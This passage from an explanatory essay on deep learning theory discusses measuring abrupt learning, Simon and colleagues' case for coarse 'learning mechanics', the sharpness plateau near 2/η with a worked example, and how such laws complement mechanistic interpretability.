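The networks were trained and tested on all four possible XOR inputs, so the experiment shows abrupt learning rather than late generalisation, although Wang reports the same pattern in a companion study of modular addition. He calculated the values before and after by splitting each run at the point where the network was already known to have learned the task. Estimating D also requires networks of several sizes (Wang used eight), so the measure cannot be used to warn of a change in a single run. It also does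 not identify the components responsible, because it ignores which layer a parameter belongs to.

### Whether a coarse law can explain

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defends a "learning mechanics" that predicts aggregate quantities without listing parts, much as physics can describe a fluid without following every particle. For flow through a pipe, for example, one number calculated from the fluid's properties, its speed and the pipe's width determines whether the flow is turbulent, even though predicting the motion in detail is extremely hard. The paper compares a theory that included everything to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use.

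Their best example for sudden changes concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. When a network trains on all its data at every step, sharpness typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A simple calculation explains this value. If w is the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature h, one step gives:

new w = (1 − ηh) × old w

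With η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w overshoots the minimum but gets closer to it. At 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the oscillations grow. Further calculations show that in real networks these oscillations push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature, which keeps sharpness near the limit. Experiments with three architectures confirmed that the plateau moves when the learning rate changes. This explains why sharpness stops rising and at what value, without referring to individual heads or neurons.

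Other coarse descriptions are useful for narrowing down a question. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) separates the approximate change in loss into three factors:

change in loss ≈ length of the update × length of the gradient × cosine of the angle between them

This can show whether progress slowed because the updates shrank, the gradient shrank, or the two became less aligned. It does not show which parts of the network were responsible.

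The main argument against coarse explanations is that laws like the one for sharpness are rare. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right variable. They count as a success the finding that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and computation increase, but nobody can yet reliably predict from first principles how steeply it will fall in realistic settings. A law for average loss also cannot predict when a particular ability will appear.

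Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, and they do not propose to replace the study of components. The two approaches can answer different questions. For the fading of in-context learning, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicted how the timing would vary, while Singh and colleagues' layer swaps narrowed down where in the network the fading happened.
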